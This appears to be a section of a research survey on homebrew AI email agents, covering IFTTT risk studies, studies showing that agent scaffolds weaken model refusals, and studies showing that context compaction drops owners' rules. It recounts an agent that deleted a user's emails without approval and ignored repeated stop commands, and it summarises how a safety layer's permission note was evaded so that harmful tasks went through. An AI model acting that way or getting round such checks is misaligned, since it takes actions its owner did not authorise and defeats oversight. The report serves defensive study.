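Not every violation was dangerous. The most common integrity violation let a reputable outside source, such as a newspaper's website, affect something only the user should control, and it was usually benign. The researchers examined 200 of the flagged recipes by hand and could think of no realistic harm from just over a third. They acknowledged that their broad labels also overestimated the number of violations, because they didn't know how individual users had set up their accounts and devices.

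### How many of the risks mattered

Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), a team that included several of the same researchers, obtained some of this missing context in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?* They collected the applets of 28 people, which contained 743 rules with one trigger and one action each. With updated labels, 57% of the rules had potential violations, slightly more than before. The team then read the titles, considered what each action could do, and asked the owners about their settings. Just over 3% of all rules could realistically cause harm by leaking secrets, and 8.6% posed serious integrity risks, for a combined total of at most about 12%.

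The difference came mostly from details that the labels ignore. All the owners of rules that used Google Drive, Google Sheets or Dropbox said the files were not shared with anyone, which removes the possible secrecy violation from a recipe like the OneDrive one. Of the rules with integrity violations, 64% only wrote to a log or notified the user, so a stranger who triggered them could do little more than annoy the user.

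About two thirds of the rules in the 8.6% were rated "serious" because they started another automation outside IFTTT, and the researchers could not see enough of it to rule out harm.

Almost all participants (96%) believed their applets were safe. Four reported harms or malfunctions, and none of these came from a secrecy or integrity violation. One person's door unlocked while they were at Disneyland because the phone's first location update still placed them at home. Another set up a rule wrongly and flooded their own Twitter account.

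None of the 28 IFTTT users had suffered an attack, which is somewhat reassuring. But even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of users who have been attacked could still be as high as 10%. They were instead drawn from home-automation forums, and people who had been badly hurt by an applet may well have left those forums.

### The email agent under the same labels

The labels also apply to an agent, with the incoming message as the trigger and each thing the agent can do as a possible action. The table leaves out the model's provider, which receives the text unless the model runs locally.

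| Response to an incoming message | Secrecy | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Show the owner a flag or a draft | private to private: safe | untrusted to trusted: violation |
| Move the message to a folder or the trash | private to private: safe | untrusted to trusted: violation |
| Save a note for later sessions | private to private: safe | untrusted to trusted: violation |
| Send a message to someone else | private to a wider audience: violation | untrusted to trusted: violation |

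Every row has an integrity violation, because any agent that reads strangers' mail and acts for its owner lets strangers influence what it does. Since this warning appears for every email agent, it is of little use in choosing between two designs. The reasons Cobb and colleagues gave for discounting violations are more informative.

Showing the owner a flag carries little risk, like an IFTTT rule that only sends a notification. But people may trust a notification as much as its supposed source. Cobb and colleagues noticed this problem with rules that emailed official weather alerts, since an attacker could send an identical-looking email. An agent's morning summary has a similar weakness, because it may restate a stranger's claim in the agent's own words.

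An email can reveal anything in the inbox, whereas a smart light can reveal very little because it is either on or off. The user of an IFTTT recipe normally fixes the action in advance, but the agent's model chooses the recipient and the wording after reading the stranger's text.

Labels should therefore cover the tools an agent has as well as the task its owner intended. An agent that watches for emails from the children's school and alerts a parent belongs in the first row if alerting is all it can do. If it also has the send tool, it belongs in the last row as well, even if it has never sent anything.

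Surbatovich and colleagues suggested letting users mark the violations they knowingly accept. They called this marking declassification when the violation releases private information and endorsement when it accepts untrusted input. A scaffold whose code waits for the owner's approval before each message does both at once, if the owner reads the message first.

### What to expect of homebrew scaffolds

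The research on shadow IT suggests that homebrew agents will be most common where the approved tool is slow, limited or missing, and that some people will keep theirs even after a good alternative arrives. If an employer blocks agents on work computers, some staff will probably forward work mail to a private account and run the agent there. The last prediction is the least certain because it rests on the vicious circle, which is untested.

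Owners will probably be careful about the risks they understand. Many will protect their passwords and perhaps buy a separate computer, as OpenClaw's early users did, but fewer will consider what a stranger's email can make the agent do. Cobb and colleagues found that explaining the risks helps only a little. After reading an explanation of secrecy and integrity violations, six of the 28 participants changed their view of how risky their applets were.

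Risk should also grow faster than the number of connections. Surbatovich and colleagues simulated users with different numbers of recipes and counted chains, in which one recipe's action triggers another. They found an average of 0.3 chains among 20 recipes and 2.0 among 40. An agent can follow any tool call with any other, so four tools allow 12 ordered pairs of different tools, and eight allow 56. Most of these pairs will be harmless, but an owner who adds a calendar or payment service is unlikely to check the new tool against all the old ones.

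A homebrew agent will also affect people other than its owner. In the study by Cobb and colleagues, at least 22% of the rules could react to family members, visitors, neighbours or others who may not have known the rules were there. An email agent can likewise react to anyone who writes to its owner, and they may not know about it.

If homebrew email agents follow the pattern in the IFTTT studies, nearly every one will contain a technical violation, far fewer will cause serious damage in any given month, and most of the early damage will come from mistakes. Yue's agent fits this pattern, since it emptied an inbox with no attacker involved. But there is good reason to doubt that the pattern will last, because OpenClaw's users are much more alike than the IFTTT users were. The 28 IFTTT users had 396 different combinations of trigger and action, 251 of which occurred only once, so an attacker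 who could exploit one rule could rarely have reused the method. OpenClaw's users run largely the same software and often the same few models, so a message that works against one inbox may work against thousands.

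## How a scaffold changes what a model refuses to do

Most OpenClaw users rely on the model provider's safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. They might reasonably expect an agent to refuse whatever its model refuses in a chat. Several studies from 2026 tested this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the software around it.

### The same model with and without a scaffold

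The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test cases in which a system does the harmful thing being tested. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, sent the same requests to a model on its own and to the same model inside a scaffold, and took the difference:

ΔASR = ASR with the scaffold − ASR without it

If a model complies with 2% of harmful requests on its own and 20% in a scaffold, ΔASR is 18 percentage points. A negative value means the scaffold made the model safer. The subtraction matters because a high rate may have little to do with the scaffold. In one test, an agent gave harmful answers to 58% of the requests, but its model did so for 56% without a scaffold.

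ΔASR measures the effect of the whole scaffold, including its instructions, its tools and the order of its calls, so it can't show which part is responsible. It also depends on how researchers count successes. Lee and colleagues sent each plainly worded request three times and counted a success if any of the three answers was harmful. One agent reached 72% by this count but averaged 50% per attempt. The higher figure is arguably more useful for a scaffold that runs every day, because someone who gets a refusal can try again.

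### Four ways to put a question to a model

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is the largest comparison, with six models from six companies, four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and 60,112 scored answers. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe) and refusal, where a model should turn down unsafe prompts but answer harmless ones that sound unsafe. Each model answered the questions in four set-ups.

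| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | The model reads the question and answers once | 75.9% |
| ReAct | The model reasons, may call a tool, reads the result and continues, for up to five rounds | 75.1% |
| Several agents | The model answers, a second copy criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | 75.0% |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers | 68.6% |

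ReAct and the critic each lowered the score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for differences too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

ReAct is essentially the email agent's execution loop, but its tiny effect in this test offers limited reassurance about an agent that can hurt people through a send tool. The test's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text. None of these could hurt anyone, and the models used them in only about a quarter of the runs.

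Some large changes also nearly cancel out in the averages because they go in opposite directions. Under map-reduce, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. Across the five models with valid sycophancy results, the net change was only 0.4 points.

Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the models under test. This is a conflict of interest, but the main result holds when Opus is excluded, as map-reduce still lowers the score by 5.6 points.

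### What a model loses when the scaffold splits its task

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and in map-reduce the calls that answer the sub-questions (the workers) normally don't see the choices. Gringras recorded the inputs of 150 map-reduce runs and found answer options in 75 of the original tasks, but in none of the first worker's inputs, three of the second's and five of the third's. The workers were therefore usually answering open questions, and the final call had to use their answers to choose between options the workers hadn't seen.

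To test whether this explained the loss, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt for 200 questions on bias and misconceptions. Four of the five models tested recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing. Opus gave 189 safe answers when called directly, 157 under map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. In a trial on 50 bias questions, DeepSeek V3.2 dropped 28 points under Gringras's map-reduce but only 4 under a version from the agent library LangChain, whose workers also see the original question. Much of the 7.3-point drop seems to come from missing information, so the drop is poor evidence that the models became more willing to do harm.

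Homebrew agents rarely answer multiple-choice questions, but they can lose other information in the same way. Suppose the owner of the email agent saves money by using a separate model call for each small job. If a call includes only the instruction "write a friendly note asking for Anna's new address", the model has no reason to refuse. It might have one if the call also included last month's email, in which Anna asked the owner to stop writing.

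Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentHazard* that harm is harder to recognise when a task is split into steps. They built harmful tasks from steps that each look acceptable, then gave the steps to models trained to detect unsafe requests. The best detector flagged 4% of the tasks from the first step alone and 27% from all the steps together. In these tasks the person making the request splits up the work, but a scaffold that splits a task could hide its purpose just as well.

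The results on Gringras's refusal benchmark fit this explanation but don't prove it. Under map-reduce, Llama 4 refused 83.2% of unsafe prompts, down from 94.4%, and GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless prompts, down from 57.1%. The average score still rose by 8.4 points. The benchmark has three harmless prompts for every unsafe one, so a scaffold that makes models refuse fewer prompts of both kinds can raise the score.

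### Harmful requests to scientific agents

Lee and colleagues directly tested compliance with harmful requests. They put four GPT models into five scaffolds designed for scientific research and sent each combination 50 harmful requests, both in plain wording and with persistent rewording. The table gives each model's attack success rate without a scaffold and the range across the five scaffolds.

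| Model | Plain wording, alone | Plain wording, in scaffolds | Persistent rewording, alone | Persistent rewording, in scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

When requests were worded plainly, three of the five scaffolds raised GPT-5.2's compliance rate from 2% to 20%, 24% and 72%. Its rate was 2% and 4% in the other two, and GPT-6-Luna's rate did not rise in any of the five. When requests were persistently reworded, all five scaffolds raised the rate for every model except GPT-5.2, which already complied with more than half of the requests without a scaffold.

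Each of the 50 requests is worth two percentage points, so small differences mean very little. Lee and colleagues also ran the persistent test only once per combination, and GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, including its own. A jump from one request to 30 is much too large to be chance, but the exact figures could easily change in a repeat.

Harmful answers from GPT-6-Luna stayed rare in the scaffold called DrugAgent, even though the model explicitly refused only 9% of the plainly worded requests there, compared with 46% on its own. This is only partly reassuring, since a reply can fail to help with a harmful request by being incomplete or technically wrong. Lee and colleagues point out that such errors are unlikely to remain a reliable protection as models improve.

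Greater scientific ability doesn't seem to explain the increase in harmful answers. DrugAgent lowered GPT-5.2's score on 50 difficult science questions from 62% to 28% while greatly increasing its harmful answers. Another scaffold, STELLA, raised the score to 76% and left harmful answers to plainly worded requests at 2%.

### One model in several frameworks

The science scaffolds are specialised tools that few people would run at home. Feng and colleagues tested software that individuals do use. They ran their 2,653 harmful tasks in OpenClaw, in Claude Code and in IFlow, another ready-made agent framework, mostly with models whose weights are public. Six models ran in all three, with these attack success rates:

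| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 82.4% |

IFlow had the highest rate for every model, while the order of OpenClaw and Claude Code varied. Feng and colleagues write that OpenClaw did consistently worse than Claude Code, but in their own figures Claude Code did worse with Kimi-K2.5, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-VL. The best framework for one model can therefore be a poor choice for its successor. An owner who upgraded from Kimi-K2 to Kimi-K2.5 in Claude Code would have seen the rate rise from 24.6% to 78.3%, while the same upgrade in OpenClaw would have lowered it.

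*AgentHazard* has no results for the models without a scaffold, so ΔASR cannot be calculated from it. Its figures are also somewhat unstable. A separate analysis of Qwen2.5-Coder in the same study gives 43.0% for Claude Code, while the main results give 57.8%. Differences of ten points or so deserve little weight, but the gap for Kimi-K2 is far larger.

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a smaller spread when they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks for personal agents. They used prompt injection attacks, so their results measure resistance to outsiders rather than refusal of the user's own requests. The attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw (which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox), and 48.6% in the lightweight Nanobot. With at most 120 test cases per framework, differences of this size could be due to chance.

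### Adding a layer that is meant to help

A scaffold can also make a model refuse more often. According to *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 went from refusing none of a set of harmful agent tasks to refusing over 90% once the scaffold included a safety check and a tool for refusing.

Khan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report more modest results in *Enmo Safety*. Their safety layer checks each request against a list of suspicious patterns, adds safety guidance to the prompt, marks outside text as untrusted and can block a risky answer. In the early rounds, with two models, it made no statistically significant difference. In a later round with six models, unsafe answers fell significantly on the two weakest, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%, but not on the other four. They made 18 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could have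 reached significance by chance. Still, a safety layer could plausibly help most where the model has the most room to improve.

A side effect of the layer may matter more to people who write their own instructions. To stop the models from refusing harmless tasks, the layer added a note to every request that passed its pattern check, saying that it had found no sign of harm and that the model should complete the task. The check was easy to evade, and the note then worked as permission for harmful tasks. When Khan and colleagues disguised harmful tasks to pass the check, one model's completion rate rose from 0% without the layer to 16% with it, and another's rose from 12% to 28%. They tested each model on 25 tasks, so each task counts for four percentage points, but rewording the note lowered the rates to 0% and 8%. The new wording also made the models refuse more harmless tasks.

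### Why the studies seem to disagree

Gringras found almost no effect for two of three scaffolds, Lee and colleagues found increases of up to 70 points, and Khan and colleagues mostly found no significant effect. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study measured. Only 125 of the 2,617 questions in Gringras's set are requests that a model should refuse. Most of the others test whether it picks the right answer about a biased passage, a popular myth or a political opinion. A scaffold could weaken refusals without changing those answers.

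The scaffolds differ too. Gringras wrote plain versions of common designs and kept the questions and model settings the same. The science agents come with their own long instructions, specialised tools and workflows. Khan and colleagues added a layer designed solely for safety, yet it sometimes increased unsafe answers.

The gap between the studies is also wider because they summarise their results differently. The 70-point increase is the largest among 20 combinations of model and scaffold. The average increase for plainly worded requests is 9.5 points across all 20, and 3.5 without DrugAgent. This is not far from what Gringras found. In both studies the average change is modest, but a few combinations show very large changes.

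The effect also depends on the model. The average increase across the five science scaffolds was 22 points for GPT-5.2, 13 for GPT-5.5, 4 for GPT-5.6-Luna and slightly below zero for GPT-6-Luna. Newer models may refuse more consistently in a scaffold, at least when requests are worded plainly, but four models from one company are too few to establish a trend. When requests were persistently reworded, the average increase over all 20 combinations of scaffold and model was still 29 points, so the evidence that scaffolds weaken refusals is strongest for users who keep trying.

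### Which part of the scaffold is responsible

A scaffold can change a model's behaviour by giving it new instructions, splitting its task, calling it repeatedly or offering it tools. Lee and colleagues say they don't know which of these caused the increases they saw. No study has separated the effects of all four in a complete agent, but some narrower experiments help.

Repeated calls alone seem to have little effect on accuracy. Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. With mild instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than four points in every model. When the instructions told the model to review its answer aggressively for bias, accuracy fell by between 2 and 22 points in all six models, often because the model answered that the passage didn't contain the answer when it did. These results may not hold for long runs, in which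 later calls also contain everything that has happened since the start.

Of a scaffold's parts, tools seem most likely to weaken a model's refusals. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested a scaffold that had tools but no planning or memory. They took harmful requests that a model had refused in a chat and sent matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call. Safety reminders in the system message reduced this share in all five models, from 37% to 11% in one case but only from 25% to 23% in another. The requests with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the access to tools.

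In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) separated the causes further by keeping each harmful request the same and changing its context one step at a time. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94% of the requests in plain conversation and 96% with a system message that described it as an agent. It refused 40% when it was also shown the relevant tools but told to reply in ordinary prose, and 10% when told to call the tools. The other seven models followed the same pattern, mostly with smaller drops, and the agent-style message alone had no consistent effect on any of them.

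This is good evidence that merely showing a model the tools can weaken its refusals. However, Rodríguez and colleagues had another model judge the replies in the conversations without tools, but counted tool calls once tools were present. This change in scoring may account for part of the drop. All eight models were also fairly small, with public weights, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports a gap between refusing in words and refusing in tool calls for every leading model tested, so the problem is probably not limited to small models.

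Results from the science agents complicate this explanation. The success rate of persistent rewording against GPT-5.5 was 2% without a scaffold and 54% in STELLA. When Lee and colleagues switched off STELLA's external tools, the rate fell only to 52%. In Biomni, another of the five agents, switching off the tools raised it from 56% to 60%. Tools therefore cannot explain most of the increase over GPT-5.5 without a scaffold, unless STELLA's code interpreter, which stayed on, was enough by itself. Most likely, several features can each weaken refusals, so removing one from a large scaffold may change little.

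The loop itself can also carry out actions the model has refused. In seven models with public weights, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that about a third of the harmful tool calls that went ahead came with a genuine written refusal in the same reply. The short execution loop described earlier checks only whether a reply contains a tool call. If the model writes that it won't send a threatening email but also requests the send tool, the loop sends the email and saves the refusal in the history. An owner could have the code hold any call that arrives with a refusal. This filter would be crude, but it would catch a failure that safety wording in the prompt can't be relied on to prevent.

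### What follows for a scaffold built at home

None of these studies sampled the scaffolds that individuals build for themselves, so there is no basis for estimating a typical ΔASR for homebrew scaffolds. The closest evidence comes from work on OpenClaw and Claude Code, but researchers ran prepared tasks in sandboxes, without the mix of skills, accounts and rules that a real owner adds.

The studies also don't show that homebrew scaffolds weaken refusals more than professional ones do. Three of the six models did worse in Claude Code, a professional product, than in OpenClaw. However, Feng and colleagues ran Claude Code with other companies' models, and it was presumably designed for Anthropic's own.

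A model's refusal rate in a chat is a poor guide to what it will do in a particular scaffold. The gap may be negligible or very large, and its direction can differ between models.

Weaker refusals will seldom show in the email agent's daily sorting, because filing newsletters involves nothing a model would refuse. They matter when somebody asks for something harmful, such as a message that impersonates a colleague, which usually hurts the recipient rather than the owner. They also matter if anyone besides the owner can give the agent instructions.

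Owners should be careful with lines they add out of impatience. An owner tired of needless questions might write that the agent has permission for everything and should never ask. The note in *Enmo Safety* was milder, and it still led models to complete harmful tasks they would otherwise have refused.

An owner can compare the model's behavior with and without the scaffold at home. The owner writes 20 requests that the model ought to refuse, sends them to the model directly, and then sends them through the scaffold with dummy tools that record each call without carrying it out. The agent is judged on whether it requests the action, regardless of what it writes alongside. Twenty requests are enough to reveal a jump like the one from 2% to 72%, but not a small change. Even if the agent refuses all 20, its true rate of compliance with requests of that kind could be as high as 14%. Lee and colleagues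 recommend repeating such tests after changing the instructions, the tools or the order of the calls, as well as after changing the model.

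## How an agent loses its user's instructions during a long run

An agent can also do damage without being asked to do anything harmful, if a restriction its owner gave drops out of the prompt. The best-known case, from February 2026, involves Summer Yue, the OpenClaw user mentioned earlier, who is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. According to the post that Willison reproduces, she had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and not to act until she said so. She wrote in follow-up posts, quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that the same workflow had worked on a small test inbox for weeks.

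The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox. Yue's screenshot shows it working on a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and then told it three times to stop, but the commands continued. She ended the run by killing the agent's processes on the Mac mini that hosted it. It isn't clear why her messages had no effect.

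Nearly everything known about the incident comes from Yue. The screenshot supports her account of the deletions and the ignored messages, but the explanation for them is her own. She wrote that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. The summary the agent continued from would confirm or refute this, but it doesn't seem to be public. Yue had also removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, but thought she might have missed one.

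Reports differ on how much email the agent deleted. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, writes that it deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central puts the loss at hundreds of emails, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt. None of the three investigated beyond what Yue had posted.

Her diagnosis is still plausible. The agent's command referred to a list of messages to keep, so the agent still had the results of its work when it ignored the condition attached to them. A summary can easily omit such a condition while keeping the results.

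### What happens during compaction

In the short execution loop described earlier, compaction would be a few extra lines at the start of each round:

```
if tokens(history) > limit:
    old, recent = split(history)
    summary = call_model(summary_prompt + old)
    history = [summary] + recent
```

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most scaffolds set `limit` at 90% to 95% of the context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* gives 75% as the current ceiling for its built-in runtime. Compaction is still used with larger windows. *Autocompact at 400k Feels About Right* (Spletzer, 2026) reports that Claude Code now offers to compact at 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), even with models that can take in a million.

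If an email uses 500 tokens, a window of 200,000 tokens holds at most 400 emails, and a window of a million holds 2,000. A test inbox with 50 messages doesn't come near either limit. Yue's agent could therefore have worked for weeks without reaching compaction, the step she believes failed. In documentation from mid-February, OpenClaw (2026) described automatic compaction as on by default, so it would have started without any action from her.

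The scaffold then splits the history. The coding agent Pi keeps roughly the most recent 20,000 tokens unchanged, or about 5 to 20 turns of conversation. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) explains that Pi sends everything older to a model in a separate request for a structured summary, with sections such as the goal, the progress so far and the key decisions. The next prompt contains the system message, the tool list, this summary, the recent turns and the user's next message, but not the original wording of the older history.

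In a very long session, the summarising model doesn't see all of the old history either, because OpenClaw caps the model's input at 160,000 characters, or about 40,000 tokens. When the history exceeds that limit, a quarter of the space goes to the user's older messages, each cut to 2,000 characters. If the request for a summary times out, OpenClaw can remove the older messages without summarising them or posting a notice in the chat.

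The full history usually remains on disk, but the agent needs a reason to look there. It can recover much of what it needs without it. A coding agent can reread its code, and the email agent can search the mailbox again to see which messages it has already filed. But the mailbox doesn't contain a rule that the owner typed in the chat.

This may be why compaction does little harm to an agent's ordinary work. When Salle and colleagues varied the compaction trigger between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well on long programming and research tasks. An owner watching the agent work competently through the inbox would see no sign that it had lost a rule.

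### Before and after one compaction

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the mechanism under controlled conditions. In each session, an agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then worked through a series of harmless steps before receiving a request whose obvious completion would break the rule, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's tool call for a violation, in this case by looking at the recipient's address.

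Chen ran nine such tasks on seven models under seven conditions, three times each, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The most relevant comparison here is between three of these conditions, with 189 episodes each. The table shows how often each model broke the rule.

| Model | No rule given | Rule visible | Rule given, then one compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
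| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The rule prevented every violation while it was visible, but one compaction undid almost two thirds of that benefit. Two models did worse after compaction than with no rule at all, though this could be chance because each figure rests on only 27 episodes. Chance doesn't explain the overall effect. When Chen repeated the test on five of the models with twice as many runs, compaction raised violations by 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

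To find out whether the missing rule was responsible, Chen had another model read 405 compacted contexts and judge whether the rule was still in them. It had survived in 90, and none of those led to a violation. It was missing from 315, and 38% of those did. The overall rate follows from these numbers:

P(violation) = P(dropped) × P(violation if dropped) + P(kept) × P(violation if kept)

= 315/405 × 38% + 90/405 × 0% ≈ 30%

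This matches the 30% in the table only by coincidence. The 405 contexts come from only five models, and two thirds of the contexts included material planted to push the rule out of the summary, an attack available to outsiders who can put text in front of an agent. The formula is still useful because it lets an owner work separately on how likely the rule is to disappear and how likely the agent is to do harm without it.

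Experiments with GLM-5.1 support the same explanation. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary without the rule, and the rate returned to 0% when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1's good result in the table seems to come from the summaries it writes. On the organisation-specific tasks, it broke the rules in 53% of runs when it continued from a summary by DeepSeek, compared with 7% from its own. OpenClaw lets owners pick a cheaper model just for the summaries, which may therefore make the agent less safe even if the model that does the work stays the same.

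Chen also found that GLM-5.1 never broke a visible rule in a long, uncompacted history, and concluded that length alone was not the cause. But that history had only 5,900 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window. A rule might still lose influence in a history of hundreds of thousands of tokens, even without compaction.

The test summaries were also deliberately short. As Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. A scaffold that allows longer summaries should lose fewer rules. But a long run goes through many compactions, and in another of Chen's tests violations rose to 78% after four.

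### Why an owner's own rules suffer most

Five of Chen's nine tasks used what the study calls soft policies, which forbid ordinary, helpful actions for reasons particular to one organisation. Examples include bans on emailing an outside address, writing in a language other than English, or spending more than $100. After compaction, violations of these rules rose by 50 points on average. The other four tasks used widely shared safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number or disabling audit logs, and violations of those rose by only 6 points.

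Models already refuse many such dangerous requests because of their training, so losing the written rule changes little. The figures measure violations, so they don't show that the summaries kept the shared norms any better.

Yue's instruction was a soft rule. Deleting old email is normal for an assistant, and a model can't know from its training that this owner wants to approve deletions first. An agent could therefore seem unaffected by compaction in tests that use only dangerous requests, even if it has lost every instruction its owner gave it.

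The place where the owner puts a rule matters as much as its content. Chen gave three models the same soft rules in four different places and measured how much compaction raised violations:

| Where the rule was | Increase in violations |
|---|---|
| System message | 0 points |
| User instruction in the chat | 50 points |
| Memory entry | 45 points |
| Tool result | 33 points |

Compaction normally leaves the system message unchanged, so the chat is the worst of the four places for an owner to put the email agent's rule about deletions.

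After the deletions, Yue's agent apologised and told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory to show her the plan and get approval before acting. That rule will protect her inbox only if the scaffold puts it back into the prompt after each compaction.

Ready-made components may introduce this problem into homebrew scaffolds. Chen tested several with DeepSeek-V4, using 20 runs for each. Violations rose from 0% to 65% with a summarising memory in the agent library LangGraph. They reached 95% with the official summariser from LangMem, a related library, and 100% with a component of Microsoft's AutoGen that discards the oldest messages. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 70% of runs with LangMem, although its own summaries had kept them in the main test.

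### Losses in longer runs and real sessions

Chen's sessions were short and artificial. Salle and colleagues studied agents that worked for up to several hours in OpenCode, an open-source coding scaffold, rebuilding existing programs from scratch. The first message contained three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. A judge model checked which of these rules each summary still contained.

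On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93. The model writes each summary partly from the previous one, so a lost rule stays lost unless somebody repeats it. Part of the increase may also come from differences between the models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. The two GPT models also compacted far more often, so they presumably wrote most of the late summaries.

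These losses occurred even though OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to record the user's constraints and preferences. Some scaffolds, such as the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing framework Inspect, let people add their own instructions for the summariser (UK AISI, *Compaction*). A reminder to keep the rules is worth adding there, but the OpenCode result suggests that it won't be dependable. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model includes in the summary what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue, though incorrectly, without the rules.

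The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not explain it. The experiment is good evidence that rules disappear, but not that losing them changes what agents do.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with Claude Code, and extracted 269 constraints that the users had stated. The next compaction summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the specifications of what to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work, such as "Wait for my approval", and 37% of the limits on what the agent could change. If an instruction on how to work has a 36% chance of disappearing at each compaction and nothing restores it, it has a 26% chance of surviving three compactions. This assumes that the risk is the same each time, which may be too pessimistic for an instruction that has already made it into one summary.

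Survival rates vary widely between studies. *Lost in Compaction* (2026), which Salle and colleagues cite, tested constraints very close to Yue's, such as not deleting any emails until the user confirms, and found that only about 17% survived. It used mostly models with public weights and cut every session off at 100,000 tokens. In Chen's graded contexts, 22% of the rules survived. The 81% figure is the most relevant to homebrew agents because it comes from real use, but only from coding sessions with one professional product. None of these figures can serve as an estimate for email agents in general.

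### When a missing rule leads to harm

Losing a rule does no damage if the agent has no means of breaking it. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on simulated tasks, separately varying whether the agent lost its restrictions and whether it could violate them. In half of the runs, the scaffold replaced the history with a summary that deliberately left out the restrictions. In half, the agent also had access to a tool that could do something forbidden. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the task. The table shows how often the agent did something unauthorised, with 300 runs in each cell.

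| | No forbidden action possible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions visible | 0% | 9% |
| Restrictions missing | 0% | 55% |

One of the six tasks in this experiment was sorting a mailbox, where the typical violation was deleting messages without authority. Agents committed violations in 31 of the 100 mailbox runs where a violation was possible, counting runs with and without visible restrictions. Across all six tasks, when restrictions were missing and the forbidden action was possible, adding time pressure or similar demands raised the violation rate from 49% to 61%.

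Ying and colleagues then tested whether compaction is dangerous in itself. They compared three versions of four other tasks, with 100 runs of each version. Agents committed no violations when they had the full history or a summary that kept the restrictions, but 87% of runs ended in a violation when the summary omitted them. These four tasks were among those that had produced the most violations before, so one should expect a lower rate elsewhere. Across all ten tasks in that part of the study, the rate without restrictions was 62%.

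The researchers decided what each summary left out, so their experiment doesn't measure how often real summaries omit a restriction. It does show that an agent working from a summary can still follow its restrictions. An owner can therefore use compaction, as long as the summaries keep the rules.

### Putting the rules back

The remedy that Chen proposes, constraint pinning, stores the rules outside the history and adds them word for word after every compaction. In the code above, only the last line has to change:

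```
    history = [rules, summary] + recent
```

Chen's version also checks that the rules are still present. It reduced violations to 0% in all seven models. The rules took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history, so their length is no reason to leave them out. Pinning also did not make the agents overcautious in tests on three models. With the rules pinned, they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was just somewhere in the history.

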